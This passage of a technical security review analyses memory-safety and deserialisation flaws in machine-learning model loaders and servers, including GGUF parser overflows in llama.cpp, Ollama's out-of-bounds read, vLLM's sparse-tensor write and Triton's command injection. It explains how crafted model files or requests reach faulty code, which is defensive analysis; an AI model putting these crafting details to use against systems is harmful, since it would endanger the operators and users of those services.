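`torch.export` produces a graph of tensor operations, which `torch.export.save` writes to a `.pt2` file. According to Mintlify's copy of the documentation, the graph represents only the tensor computation, without Python control flow or data structures, and includes constraints on the tensors' shapes. For the small layer described earlier, it would contain the multiplication, the addition and the replacement of negatives, perhaps with a rule that the input must have four columns.

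An exported program's graph limits a file's author more than a general programming language would. The kernels still aren't safe, because the graph calls native operators and someone who edits the file can change their arguments. A .pt2 file also stores weights and other objects alongside the graph, and the way PyTorch reads those led to CVE-2026-4538.

ez-lbz (2026), in *pytorch PyTorch 2.10.0 Release deserialize*, reported that `torch.export.load` gives its caller no way to insist on safe loading. There are two ways for the function to end up using ordinary pickle. The file's own configuration for the weights can request it. Alternatively, an error during the first attempt to load an object can make PyTorch try again with `weights_only=False`.

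The retry presumably exists so that legitimate models with unusual types still load. But the restricted loader also raises an error when it meets a forbidden function, and the unrestricted retry then calls that function. As in CVE-2025-32434, the file's contents determine whether the safe loader's restrictions hold. Pickle runs the code by design, so CVE-2026-4538 is unsafe deserialisation, not memory corruption. OSV's *PyTorch pt2 Loading deserialization* (2026) classifies it as both unsafe deserialisation and poor input validation.

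CVE-2026-4538 scores 1.9 under CVSS 4.0, with exactly the same properties as the GitHub-reviewed record for CVE-2025-3000. CVE-2025-32434 was rated critical, although both it and CVE-2026-4538 let a model file run code when a user loads it. For CVE-2025-32434, GitHub assumed a network attack with severe effects. VulDB, the vulnerability database that assigned CVE-2026-4538, assumed a local attack with limited effects. A team that sorts its repairs by score would leave CVE-2026-4538 until last, even if it regularly downloads .pt2 files.

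The maintainers' position is unclear. ez-lbz proposed a change in pull request 176791, and VulDB accepted the report on 21 March 2026. According to the CVE description, published the next day, the project "has not reacted yet". OSV's record still had that sentence after an update in July, but the wording may be unrevised since March, so it's weak evidence that the maintainers stayed silent.

Debian's *CVE-2026-4538* lists no fixed version and classes the issue as minor. It marks PyTorch 1.7.1 and 1.13.1 as vulnerable, although both predate `torch.export`, so its list doesn't show which releases contain the fault. The CVE record itself names only 2.10.0. Until a fix is confirmed, setting `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` should block the unrestricted retry wherever it goes through `torch.load`, but it will also reject models that need types weights-only loading doesn't allow.

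## Weight-only file formats and their parsers

Checkpoints, TorchScript files and exported programs can all carry instructions as well as weights. Other formats hold only numbers and a description of them. Two widely used ones are GGUF, the format of llama.cpp, and safetensors, from Hugging Face. People often call such files safe to load, and they are safe from the usual pickle attack because they cannot name a function for the loader to call.

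A weight-only file still describes its tensors with numbers that native code turns into memory sizes, loop bounds and addresses. Safety therefore depends on the parser that reads the file and on the code that later uses the tensors.

### What a GGUF file contains

llama.cpp is a C and C++ program for running language models on one's own hardware, and ggml is the tensor library underneath it. Tokarev and Itach (2026), in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, name Ollama, LM Studio, Jan and GPT4All among the products that use llama.cpp as their engine, so a flaw in its parser can affect a lot of software.

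According to ggml's specification, *gguf.md*, a GGUF file contains a header, metadata, a description of each tensor and the weights, in that order. Almost every field before the weights affects how the parser uses memory.

| Field | Form in the file | What the parser does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor count | 64-bit integer | Reserves space for that many descriptions and loops over them |
| Metadata count | 64-bit integer | Does the same for metadata entries |
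| Strings, including names | 64-bit length, then the bytes | Reserves space for the string and copies that many bytes |
| Metadata type | 32-bit code | Looks up how many bytes a value takes |
| Arrays in the metadata | Type code, 64-bit element count, then the elements | Multiplies count by element size to get an allocation |
| Number of dimensions | 32-bit integer, at most 4 | Loops that many times to read the dimensions |
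| Dimensions | One 64-bit integer each | Computes the tensor's strides and its size in bytes |
| Tensor type | 32-bit code | Looks up how many bytes the numbers take |
| Offset | 64-bit integer, counted from the start of the weights | Computes the address of the tensor's first byte |
| Alignment | Metadata entry, 32 if absent | Rounds positions in the file up to a multiple of this number |

The 3 by 4 float32 tensor from the earlier examples would have dimensions 4 and 3, in that order, because ggml lists the dimension with the smallest stride first. If it is the first tensor in the file, its offset is 0. Its description doesn't include its size, so the parser has to calculate it as 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 bytes.

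The next tensor can't start at byte 48, because every offset must be a multiple of the alignment. The specification rounds a position x up with this formula, where A is the alignment:

aligned position = x + (A − (x mod A)) mod A

For x = 48 and A = 32, the result is 48 + 16 = 64. An alignment of 0 would make the formula divide by zero, so the parser has to reject that value before applying the formula.

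GGUF has no field for the total length of the weights either, so the parser must get the file's length from the operating system and check that each tensor's calculated end falls within it. If the parser skips that check or miscalculates the end, it can't use anything else in the file to detect a tensor that extends past the end of the file.

### How a size can wrap to zero

Suppose a file describes a tensor of 2⁶² elements of 4 bytes each. The tensor needs 2⁶⁴ bytes, but the largest number an unsigned 64-bit integer can hold is 2⁶⁴ − 1, so the product wraps round to 0. A parser could then go wrong as follows:

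1. It checks that the number of elements fits in a signed 64-bit integer. The limit is 2⁶³ − 1, so 2⁶² passes.
2. It multiplies by 4 and gets a size of 0 bytes.
3. It checks that offset + size does not exceed the length of the weights. With a size of 0, any offset inside the file passes.
4. Later code loops over 2⁶² elements and soon leaves the tensor's memory.

The bounds check in step 3 is in the right place and compares the right quantities, but one of them has already overflowed. The parser can prevent this by dividing the largest 64-bit value by the element size before it multiplies, and rejecting any tensor with more elements than the result. For 4-byte elements, the limit is (2⁶⁴ − 1) / 4, rounded down, which is 2⁶² − 1. This tensor exceeds it by one element.

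The addition in step 3 can wrap too. A safer version first checks that the offset is no greater than the length, then that the size is no greater than the length minus the offset.

### The calculation behind CVE-2026-33298

ggml doesn't simply multiply the dimensions together. For types that store each number separately, its function `ggml_nbytes` adds up the distance to the last element and the size of that element:

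size = element size + (n₀ − 1) × b₀ + (n₁ − 1) × b₁ + (n₂ − 1) × b₂ + (n₃ − 1) × b₃

Here n₀ to n₃ are the four dimensions, with 1 for any that the tensor doesn't use, and b₀ to b₃ are the strides in bytes. For the 3 by 4 tensor, the dimensions are 4, 3, 1 and 1, and the first two strides are 4 and 16. The formula gives 4 + 3 × 4 + 2 × 16 + 0 + 0 = 48 bytes, the correct size. It is the earlier formula for a tensor's furthest position, converted to bytes, and it also works for views with unusual strides.

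llama.cpp's *Heap Buffer Overflow via Integer Overflow in GGUF Tensor Parsing* (2026) explains that any of the products can wrap. If one of them is exactly 2⁶⁴, that dimension adds nothing, and the function returns the size of a much smaller tensor. The advisory gives the example of a result of about 4 MB for a tensor that would need exabytes (billions of gigabytes). The loader had checked only that the number of elements fitted in a signed 64-bit integer.

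A wrong tensor size of 4 MB is harder to notice than a wrong size of 0, because many real tensors are that large. A check that rejects empty tensors would not have caught the 4 MB error.

The advisory recommends using checked arithmetic, which reports an overflow instead of returning the wrapped result, in `ggml_nbytes` and in the stride calculation. It also recommends that the loader verify that the total number of bytes, not just the number of elements, fits in the machine's address range. The loader's check would stop a bad file early, while the check in `ggml_nbytes` would also protect tensors that come from elsewhere in the program.

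According to the official CVE record, published in March 2026, build b7824 contains a fix and all earlier builds are affected. The advisory also gives b7824 as the patched build but lists only builds before b7437 as affected, so the status of b7437 through b7823 is unclear. It is safer to treat b7824 as the minimum build for this flaw. Both sources list a score of 7.8, for a local attack that requires a user to load the file, and describe code execution only as a potential result.

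### Repairs to the parser since 2024

Early versions of the parser had far simpler problems. In *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities*, an article from the data company Databricks, Archibald reported that the parser did almost no bounds checking and described five heap overflows, CVE-2024-25664 to CVE-2024-25668. Four occurred because the parser multiplied an unchecked count (of metadata entries, tensors, array elements or strings in an array) by the size of a record or element. The product could wrap, in which case the parser reserved too little memory but still looped up to the original count.

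In the fifth, the parser added 1 to a string's length before reserving memory, so the largest possible length wrapped to 0. It then copied the string using the original length. Archibald also found that the parser used a type code from the file as an index into a table of sizes without checking that the table had such an entry.

Researchers at the security group Talos looked at the same code and noted in their *Vulnerability Report* on the tensor count that each description takes 88 bytes in memory. The multiplication therefore wraps for counts above about 2 × 10¹⁷, far more than any real model has. A parser could reject such counts by comparing them with the file size, without any special arithmetic, because a description takes at least 24 bytes in the file even with an empty name and no dimensions. A 1,200-byte file, for example, can hold at most 50.

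Talos' *Vulnerability Report* (2024) on CVE-2024-21802 describes a heap overflow in the code that reads a tensor's dimensions. ggml has room for four dimensions per tensor, but the parser reads the number of dimensions from the file. If it doesn't check that number, it can write a fifth dimension past the end of the array.

ggml's developers merged fixes for all six of Archibald's findings on 29 January 2024, six days after the report. Overflows kept turning up in less obvious calculations:

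- OSV's *CVE-2025-49847* (2025) concerns the model's vocabulary, the list of text fragments it can read and write. The code converted a fragment's length to a signed 32-bit integer before comparing it with the space available. A very large length could become negative, which passed the comparison, and the copy then used the original length.
- OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) describes an integer overflow in the parser's main function that could lead to reads and writes outside the heap block.
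- OSV's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) describes another overflow in the same function, in the calculation of how much memory to reserve. It got round the fix for CVE-2025-53630.

The third case shows the weakness of repairing one expression at a time, because a parser computes several totals from the same fields and each total needs its own protection. The release notes for llama.cpp build b8146, which fixed CVE-2026-27940, list a broader set of repairs, including overflow checks in the functions that create tensors and objects, limits on strings and arrays, and a check for negative tensor types.

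The parser is also better structured than it was in 2024. In a copy of ggml's code in the Firefox source tree, it stores a metadata value as a block of bytes with a known length. When other code requests element i, the parser first checks that the block is long enough to contain it.

In May 2026, someone identified only by an email address posted six more findings to a public mailing list. oss-security's *Security Advisory* (2026) rates one of them critical: the alignment has no upper limit, so rounding up a position can overflow. However, the advisory describes this overflow only on 32-bit systems, which few people use to run language models.

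Two of the other findings concern excessive memory use. The parser accepts strings of up to 1 GB and arrays of up to about a billion elements, and the advisory multiplies these limits to get a theoretical maximum of one exabyte. If the parser reads strings in order, a small file couldn't cause an allocation that large, because the file would have to contain each string in full before the parser moved on to the next. A single 1 GB allocation could still be a problem on a machine with little memory.

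The C++ parser rejects tensors with more than four dimensions, but the Python reader that ggml supplies for inspecting and converting files does not, so an invalid dimension count could make it try to read about 32 GB. Someone who opens a suspicious file with the Python reader to see whether it is safe would be using the parser that lacks this check.

The remaining three findings are a risky conversion between integer types and two possible divisions by zero. One of the possible divisions by zero results from an unchecked type code, as in 2024. The old code read outside its table, but the newer code returns a size of 0, so the likely result is a crash rather than a corrupted heap. The advisory appeared on the day its author found the flaws, which left the developers no time to confirm or dispute them.

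In August 2026, Tokarev and Itach, researchers at the data-security company Cyera, published ten CVEs for llama.cpp. They looked for flaws at three trust boundaries, one of which was GGUF metadata. The parser weakness they describe is consistent with earlier flaws. Header fields determine how much memory to reserve and how far to read, and code that doesn't check them against the actual length of the data can read or write out of bounds.

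The two attacks that Tokarev and Itach explain at length exploit use-after-free bugs outside the parser, in an Android sample and in llama.cpp's server. Five of the ten flaws were still unpatched in build b9445 when they checked it on 1 June. At least four of those five are outside the GGUF parser. Two are in the server, one is in a function that prepares batches of input, and one is in the code that restores a saved session. A saved session is also a file of numbers, though, and Tokarev and Itach advise against restoring one from an untrusted source.

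### Server memory in a new model file

Ollama lets users download, run and create language models. When someone creates a model from a GGUF file, Ollama can quantise it, storing each weight in fewer bits to save memory. GCVE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) describes an out-of-bounds read during this step in versions before 0.17.1.

The server did not check each tensor's offset and size against the length of the file. Suppose a file describes the 3 by 4 tensor, which needs 48 bytes, but contains only the first 20. The other 28 bytes would come from neighbouring memory, as with the oversized storage in PyTorch's CVE-2026-24747. The converter would convert all 48 bytes as weights and write the result to the new model file.

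Most out-of-bounds reads are of limited use to an attacker because the program discards the result or crashes. Here the program saved the result in a file, which an attacker could send to another server using Ollama's function for uploading models. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) lists prompts, conversations and secret keys among the data that could leak. The quantiser normally copies numbers from one file to another, so the copied memory would look like any other weights.

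Ollama's developers wrote this code in Go, which normally checks every array access and stops the program if one is out of range. According to The CyberSec Guru's *Critical Ollama Vulnerabilities*, the faulty code used Go's `unsafe` package, which lets programmers bypass those checks. A parser written in a memory-safe language can therefore still access memory out of range if its code bypasses the checks.

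In version 0.17.1, the parser now verifies that offset plus size does not exceed the file's length, and the quantiser verifies the length of its data before the unsafe read. The second check would still help if a future change let a bad tensor past the first.

The CVSS score is 9.1, for an attack in which anyone on the network can send the file without a password or any action by a user. CVE-2026-33298 scored 7.8 as a local attack that needs a user to load the file. GCVE says Ollama accepts connections only from the same machine by default, while Cyera says it listens on all network interfaces. A startup log in *Lethal Language Models*, a 2025 conference talk on Ollama, supports GCVE's account. Cyera counted about 300,000 servers exposed to the internet, so many operators evidently change the setting or run Ollama in other ways.

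### Valid fields that don't fit together

A parser that compared every size with the real length of the file would avoid all the flaws described so far, but other errors would remain. In *Lethal Language Models*, Gerste (2025) presented three flaws in C++ code that Ollama 0.6.8 used to load models that process images. In each case, the GGUF file itself could be well formed.

In the first, the code copied a metadata string into a 32-byte field without checking the string's length. GGUF permits longer strings, so the parser would not reject them. In the second, the code checked that a metadata value was an array but not that its elements were strings. An array of numbers would pass this check, and the code would treat some of the numbers as the addresses of strings, which is type confusion.

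The third flaw involves two metadata entries. One gives the number of layers in the model, and the code creates a list with one element per layer. The other is an array of layer numbers to mark in that list. A model with 8 layers has valid layer numbers from 0 to 7, so a 20 in the array would make the code write outside the list, even though 8 and 20 are both reasonable integers on their own.

Gerste used this flaw to run code, which has been demonstrated for few of the other flaws in this section. The demonstration used a build of Ollama that loads at a fixed address. The official release loads at an unpredictable address, and Gerste had earlier put the project aside because of that protection.

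Keys, in *AI Security at Scale*, a 2026 conference talk, generalises from cases like these. Keys argues that a model file "can parse successfully" while dangerous relations between individually valid fields go unchecked. The talk covers llama.cpp, TensorFlow Lite, ONNX (a format for exchanging models between frameworks), two servers for language models and several quantisation tools. It identifies three recurring patterns:

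- two parts of the program disagree about how much data there is, as in Ollama's quantiser;
- two lists that should correspond have different numbers of items, like the positions and values of a sparse tensor;
- an index refers to something that doesn't exist, like layer 20 of 8.

These patterns are forms of the redundant-metadata problem in packed sequences, but here the metadata comes from an untrusted file. The third pattern goes beyond that problem because the bad values can be in the file's weights section, which parsers normally treat as plain data.

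Keys's main example is GPTQModel, ModelCloud's library for quantising models and running them. A quantised model often divides its weights into groups and stores a scale and a zero point (the integer that represents zero) for each group. The kernel recovers an approximate weight by subtracting the group's zero point from the stored integer and multiplying the result by the group's scale. A tensor called `g_idx` records which group each row of weights belongs to.

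If a matrix has 128 rows in four groups, `g_idx` has 128 entries, each of which should be between 0 and 3. If one of them is 9, the kernel tries to read a tenth scale when only four exist. A parser that checks the tensor's name, shape and element type, and that the file contains all of its bytes, will still accept the tensor because all of these are correct. Only code that interprets `g_idx` entries as group numbers can detect the error.

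OSV's *CVE-2026-86288* (2026) describes the flaw as an out-of-bounds read in GPTQModel up to version 7.2.0 and lists 7.3.0 as the fixed version. The faulty kernel is written in Triton, a Python-like language for GPU code, so avoiding C++ did not prevent the error.

The severity score is only 2.1, which seems reasonable on the public evidence. The kernel uses the stray value to compute weights, so the usual result would be a failed GPU operation or a model that outputs nonsense. An attacker who wanted to learn the value would have to infer it from the model's output.

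In the talk, Keys distinguishes four levels of evidence: a suspicion based on source code, proof that a file can get the bad value past the loader, evidence of the faulty access in native code, and a demonstrated effect. For GPTQModel, Keys traces values from a checkpoint to an out-of-bounds read on the GPU, through the launcher that the library uses in production. This is stronger evidence than calling a kernel directly with bad arguments, as many fuzzers do, but it doesn't show that anyone could steal data this way.

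The same mistake occurred in ONNX Runtime, an unrelated Microsoft project for running ONNX models. The CPU and CUDA code for its `MatMulNBits` operator used values from `g_idx` directly as indices into the scales and zero points. *Validate g_idx values in MatMulNBits to prevent OOB read* adds a check that the values are in range, along with tests.

### The case for safetensors

Hugging Face designed safetensors as a replacement for pickle, and the format is much simpler than GGUF. The first 8 bytes give the length of the header, which is a JSON object. Everything after the header is weights. For each tensor, the header gives the element type, the shape, and the start and end positions of the data. The header can also include text labels, but nothing else.

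The 3 by 4 tensor would have the type F32, the shape [3,4] and the positions 0 and 48. This states the size twice, since the type and shape already imply 48 bytes, and the parser uses the repetition as a check. It applies these rules before it hands over any tensor:

- the header can't be longer than 100 MB;
- the size implied by the type and shape must equal the end position minus the start position, and an overflow in the calculation is an error;
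- the first tensor starts at position 0, and each later one starts where the previous one ended;
- the last tensor ends exactly where the file ends.

These rules would stop the main GGUF errors described above. A tensor of 2⁶² four-byte elements fails the second rule because the checked multiplication detects the overflow. A file that describes 48 bytes but contains 20 fails the last rule. The rules also prevent tensors from overlapping and allow no gaps between them where someone could hide other data.

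Hugging Face wrote the main parser in Rust, which, like Go, checks the bounds of array and slice accesses. If the developers had forgotten one of the rules, an invalid position would most likely stop the program instead of exposing its memory. The parser still needs its explicit overflow check, because Rust's ordinary arithmetic wraps silently in optimised builds by default.

Safetensors has also had an external review, which Hugging Face, Stability AI and the research group EleutherAI commissioned from the security company Trail of Bits. Trail of Bits spent two weeks on it in March 2023, according to its *SafeTensors* (2023). Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) lists ten findings, nine of which concerned data validation. The reviewers rated none of the ten high severity, three medium, three low and three informational, and left one undetermined.

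The most notable finding was that the parser did not compare the header closely enough with the size of the data, so a safetensors file remained valid even after someone appended other content to it. That allowed polyglots, files valid in two formats at once, such as safetensors and ZIP. Two programs could then read different models from the same file, and a scanner might approve one while the user ran the other. This defeats the purpose of inspecting a file before loading it, although it isn't memory corruption.

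EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the developers closed this gap and clarified the specification, and that the review found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution. The sponsors had an interest in that conclusion, but the reviewers' own severity counts support it. Two weeks is short for a security review, although it allows a more thorough check of a small parser than of something the size of PyTorch. The review is now more than three years old, and it does not cover other people's parsers for the same format.

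### What happens after loading

This evidence strongly suggests that safetensors is safe to parse, but that covers only the time until the program receives its tensors. Unit 42, the Palo Alto Networks research team, points out that formats of this kind don't protect against conventional attacks on the applications and libraries that use the models.

According to ModelCloud's changelog, GPTQModel dropped support for "unsafe .bin weights", meaning pickle files, as a security measure. That removed the easiest way for a model file to run code, but a safetensors file can still carry a `g_idx` tensor with a 9 in it. The header rules apply to the tensor's position and size, not its contents. They don't check the positions in a sparse tensor or the `batch_sizes` of a packed sequence either.

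Other relations hold between separate files. A safetensors model normally comes with a configuration file that gives, for example, the size of the vocabulary. If that size is 32,000 but the table that holds a row of weights for each vocabulary entry has only 30,000 rows, each file is still valid on its own. Native code that checks entry numbers only against the configuration will then accept entry 31,000 and read past the end of the table.

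The code that builds the model can check for this, because it defines which tensors contain indices and what they refer to. A general format doesn't contain that information, so its designers can't fix the problem with another header rule. For a tensor such as `g_idx`, which stays the same after loading, the model-building code can compare every value with the number of groups once, before the first kernel runs. This avoids slowing the kernel's loop with a check, provided that nothing can change the tensor later.

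## Local and remote routes to vulnerable code

Reachability is whether an attacker's input can get to the faulty code in a real deployment. It depends mostly on the software around a kernel, and CVSS partly captures it in the attack vector metric.

### What "local" and "network" mean in CVSS

The attack vector has four possible values. CERT/CC's *Attack Vector*, a page from a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, gives definitions that amount to this:

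- Network: the vulnerable program receives the attack through a network connection, and the attacker may be anywhere on the internet.
- Adjacent: the program uses a network, but the attack works only from nearby, such as from the same local network, the same VPN or within Bluetooth range.
- Local: the attacker either has access to the machine or relies on a user to do something there, such as open a malicious document.
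- Physical: the attacker has to touch the machine.

In CVSS, a "local" attacker can be someone who logs in over SSH from another country, or a stranger whose file the victim downloads and opens. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), published by FIRST, which maintains CVSS, tells analysts to score a flaw in a document parser as local however the document arrived, even through a link to a website.

The guide has a different rule for libraries, under which an analyst scoring a library on its own should assume the reasonable worst case. FIRST's example is a library that converts images. Some programs will probably pass it untrusted images from a network, so the analyst should choose "network" as the attack vector and explain the assumption. Each product that contains the library needs its own score. If the product opens only local files, the vector becomes local, and if it never calls the faulty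 function, the severity is 0.

Similar flaws in model loaders can be given different attack vectors, possibly because a loader is both a document parser and part of a library. CVE-2026-24747, in PyTorch's restricted loader, is scored as a network attack, while CVE-2026-33298, in llama.cpp's GGUF parser, is scored as a local one. In both cases, the attacker supplies a model file and a user has to load it.

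Operators can also adjust a score for their own network. If a firewall keeps a vulnerable server off the internet, FIRST allows them to change the attack vector from "network" to "adjacent". In the guide's example, a flaw in the MySQL database, this lowers the score only from 5.1 to 4.9. The practical effect can be much larger, because the firewall may limit the possible attackers to the staff of one company.

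### Four routes to one operator

An operator that converts a sparse tensor to a dense one can write outside the memory allocated for the result if it doesn't check the sparse tensor's list of positions. An attacker's data might reach such an operator in four ways.

| Route | Who chooses the positions | Usual vector | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user calls the operator in their own process | The user | Local | The ability to run Python in that process |
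| A victim opens a downloaded file | The file's author | Local, with user interaction | A victim who loads the file, and a program that converts the tensor |
| A service decodes an uploaded image or recording | Usually the service's own code | Network | An upload that leads the service to compute a bad position |
| A server accepts tensors in requests | The client | Network, or adjacent behind a firewall | Access to the server |

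The first route rarely gives an attacker anything new, as with PyTorch's `caching_allocator_delete`. The second gives the attacker a lot of control over the data, but someone has to load the file.

An attacker who uploads media doesn't need a victim but has less influence over the tensors, because the service fixes most of the arguments and the attacker chooses only the picture or sound. However, the decoder that turns the upload into a tensor is often native code too, and it reads bytes that the attacker directly controls.

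In the last route, a server accepts whole tensors, so a client can choose their shape, positions and values without persuading anyone to open anything. This comes close to letting the client call operators directly, which Deng and colleagues noted an application's users can't normally do.

### A tensor inside a request to vLLM

A client of the language-model server vLLM normally sends text, which the server splits into tokens (words or parts of words). The model looks up each token in a table to get a row of numbers called an embedding. According to vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, a client can instead send these rows directly, as a saved PyTorch tensor encoded as text. The tensor has one row per token, and the number of columns depends on the model.

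In an advisory on CVE-2025-62164, vLLM (2025) published the few lines of code that received these tensors. They did four things:

1. Decode the text to recover the bytes of the saved tensor.
2. Load it with `torch.load` and `weights_only=True`, placing the result in ordinary memory instead of on a GPU.
3. Check that the result was a tensor with one of three floating-point element types.
4. Call `to_dense()`, which converts a sparse tensor to a dense one.

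Suppose a small model uses four numbers per token. A prompt of three tokens is a 3 by 4 tensor, and its dense form needs 48 bytes. To convert a sparse version to dense form, native code reserves that much memory, fills it with zeros and writes each value at its listed position, much as ScatterNd does. An entry for row 7, column 0 would begin at byte 112, well past the end of the block.

The first three steps would not catch the bad row. The restricted loader permits sparse tensors, and loading this one requires no forbidden function. It is also a tensor with an acceptable element type. Catching the problem requires comparing each position with the shape, which neither vLLM nor PyTorch did.

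The sender chooses both the values and their positions, and so has some control over what the server writes and where. vLLM therefore classified the flaw as a "write-what-where condition" as well as an out-of-bounds write. The advisory describes a crash as the direct result and code execution as possible, but does not demonstrate code execution.

#### Why PyTorch did not catch it

PyTorch can check a sparse tensor's invariants, the rules that a valid sparse tensor must satisfy, such as that every position falls within its shape. `torch.load` used to run these checks at the end of loading. The PyTorch 2.8.0 release notes list a change to skip them when loading sparse tensors "from external storage".

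The notes describe the change in one line under "Performance", although they have a long section on changes that might break existing programs. A developer looking for changes that affected safety could easily have missed it.

vLLM's two advisories date PyTorch's behaviour differently. The first blames the change in 2.8.0, while the second, vLLM's *Missing validation of multimodal embeddings leading to DoS and potential RCE* (2026), says that PyTorch has disabled the checks by default since about version 2.0. Both can be right. The general setting for building sparse tensors was probably off from about 2.0, while `torch.load` kept making its own checks until 2.8.0.

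According to PyTorch's documentation for *check_sparse_tensor_invariants*, the checks are still disabled by default, though a program can turn them on for the whole process or for one block of code. They are off because examining every position slows PyTorch down. That default is reasonable for tensors a program has just built itself, but poor for tensors from untrusted sources.

The conversion to dense form was added to vLLM deliberately, in a pull request meant to support sparse tensors and tensors saved on devices that the server didn't have. A reviewer called the change "a solid contribution" and reported only a minor problem, in the new test. The flaw depended on both this conversion and PyTorch's decision to skip the checks, each of which made sense within its own project.

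#### Two repairs

NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail* lists vLLM versions from 0.10.2 up to, but not including, 0.11.1 as affected. In those versions, anyone with access to the server's text-completion API could send it a tensor. The vulnerability's score is 8.8, for a network attack that needs few privileges and no action by anyone else.

Sources disagree about whether an attacker needs an account. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* describes the route as unauthenticated but lists the required privileges as "low", which normally implies a login. In practice, whether an attacker needs credentials depends on whether the operator has set up the server to require a password or key.

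The fix in version 0.11.1 turned prompt embeddings off by default but did not change the conversion. In January 2026, vLLM's second advisory called this "not sufficient" because a server was still vulnerable if its operator turned the feature back on. Version 0.13.0 checks that the positions are valid, not negative and within bounds.

The second advisory still gives the affected range as ending before 0.11.1, which contradicts its own explanation. NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026), published five months later, corrects the range to 0.10.2 up to, but not including, 0.13.0. A team that had upgraded to 0.11.1 because of the first CVE would have learned that the feature was still unsafe only by noticing the second CVE or reading the advisory closely.

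A sparse tensor with valid positions can still use too much memory because of its shape. A tensor with a declared shape of a million rows and 4,096 columns but only one listed value takes very little space in a request, yet it needs about 16 GB when converted to a dense float32 tensor. A server therefore has to limit the shape before the conversion, as well as checking the positions.

vLLM's documentation warns that an embedding of the wrong shape may crash the engine and advises operators to enable the option only for trusted users. That advice moves the trust boundary from the tensor to the client, so a public service would have to leave the feature off.

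Other products can also expose the same code. Red Hat's product data in NVD lists Red Hat AI Inference Server as affected and two related Red Hat products as unaffected. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* shows how to enable the option in Dynamo, which can pass such tensors to vLLM. An administrator who looks only for servers installed under the name vLLM could miss both Red Hat AI Inference Server and Dynamo.

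### A GIF that ends too early

torchvision is PyTorch's companion library for images. NVD's *CVE-2026-65918 Detail* (2026) describes an out-of-bounds read in its GIF decoder in versions up to 0.28.0. The input is a malformed or truncated GIF.

The decoder keeps the file's bytes in a tensor and copies out more whenever the GIF parser requests them. If 20 bytes remain and the parser requests 50, the decoder should copy only 20. According to *CVE-2026-65918*, an AI-generated analysis from the cloud-security company Wiz, the code calculated the smaller number correctly but passed the larger one to the copying function. In this example, the last 30 bytes would come from whatever lay next in memory.

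A service can reach this code even if its developers never meant it to accept GIFs, because torchvision's general functions for reading images choose a decoder based on the file's first bytes. Checking that the file's name ends in ".jpg" would not prevent this.

An attacker might be able to crash any service that decodes the file, but can leak memory only if the service sends back something that depends on the stray bytes, such as a resized copy of the image. A classifier that returns only a label such as "cat" would reveal very little.

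The same fix corrected a second error, which the CVE description leaves out. A GIF can contain several frames, each with its own position on the canvas, and the decoder didn't check that each frame fit inside the canvas. For example, a frame two pixels wide that starts at the last column of the canvas extends one pixel past the edge. Wiz quotes the torchvision maintainer who merged the fix as saying that the code might try to write outside the tensor's memory.

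The CVE's score of 7.1 assumes no effect on integrity, which fits the read but not the write. It also assumes that the attack arrives over the network and requires some ordinary action by a user. The vector would normally be local if a person opened a GIF, and no user action would be needed if a service decoded uploads automatically, so the score fits neither deployment well.

torchvision's developers merged the fix on 22 June 2026 and also applied it to the 0.28 branch. NVD identifies the fix by its commit, 4e05dc2, and gives no release number, so users have to check that their copy includes that commit. Debian's *CVE-2026-65918* lists every packaged version as vulnerable, including 0.27.0 in its development branches, and calls the problem minor. Until they can upgrade, services that don't need GIFs can refuse them, provided that they check the file's contents.

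### Triton: when clients can load models

NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server runs models from several frameworks and accepts requests over a network. It is unrelated to the Triton language used for the GPTQModel kernel. In *Breaking AI Inference Systems*, Ventuzelo and Benazzouz describe attacking the server for Pwn2Own Berlin, a 2025 contest that pays researchers for working attacks.

The main finding, CVE-2025-23316, was a flaw in Triton's Python backend, which runs models written in Python. To start a model, Triton put the model's name into a shell command without checking for characters that have a special meaning to the shell, so an attacker could use a crafted name to run their own commands. The attacker needed to reach Triton's API and have it load a model. NVIDIA released a fix in September 2025 and rated the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

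This is a command injection and involves no memory error. The researchers also found memory errors that a client could reach over the network. Triton did not limit how deeply JSON could be nested, and some requests led it to release memory incorrectly and crash. This affected several endpoints, including those for logging and running models.

Loading a malicious PyTorch model in Triton also revealed addresses in the process's memory, which could help an attacker exploit another flaw. On a desktop computer, someone has to open a malicious model for the attack to work. If a server loads models at a client's request, the client can both supply the file and trigger the loading. A flaw that counts as local in the library can then be exploited remotely through the server.

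Seven teams attacked Triton at the contest, and five succeeded. Four of the five used flaws that NVIDIA already knew about. Before the contest, four NVIDIA engineers examined Triton and another target and found more than 20 bugs. NVIDIA published 17 CVEs that August and five more in September. These successes are strong evidence that attackers could take over a Triton server remotely, though they don't show how many operators allowed clients to load models.

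### llama-server: a model freed during a request

llama-server is the web server that comes with llama.cpp. Its option `--sleep-idle-seconds` unloads the model after a period without requests, which frees memory for other programs. Tokarev and Itach found that the server could unload the model while a request still needed it:

1. A request arrives, and the thread handling it checks that the model is loaded.
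2. The thread releases its lock and starts parsing the request, which may take some time if the request is long.
3. The main thread decides that the server has been idle long enough and frees the model, including its vocabulary.
4. The first thread uses the old address of the vocabulary to split the text into tokens.

The last step is a use-after-free. In the earlier cases, a number in the input was wrong, but here every part of the request can be valid. The check in step 1 is correct when the thread makes it but out of date by step 4. To fix this, the server must keep the model loaded until the thread has finished with it, or hold the lock while using the vocabulary. It should also clear the old address when it frees the model.

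CVE-2026-43631 and CVE-2026-43632 have the same cause but different entry points. CVE-2026-43632 covers six functions that use the vocabulary outside the main task queue, including one that converts text to tokens without running the model. Tokarev and Itach say this makes the error easier to trigger through these functions.

To exploit either flaw, an attacker must be able to send requests to a server whose operator has turned the option on. According to Tokarev and Itach, llama-server requires no password by default and typically accepts connections from other machines. The flaws' scores are 9.2 under CVSS 4.0 and 8.1 under CVSS 3.1, but a server that never unloads its model isn't exposed to either.

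The researchers influenced the address the server read from in about 1 of every 100 attempts on Linux. They did not achieve code execution, which would have required bypassing address randomisation and building a convincing fake vocabulary.

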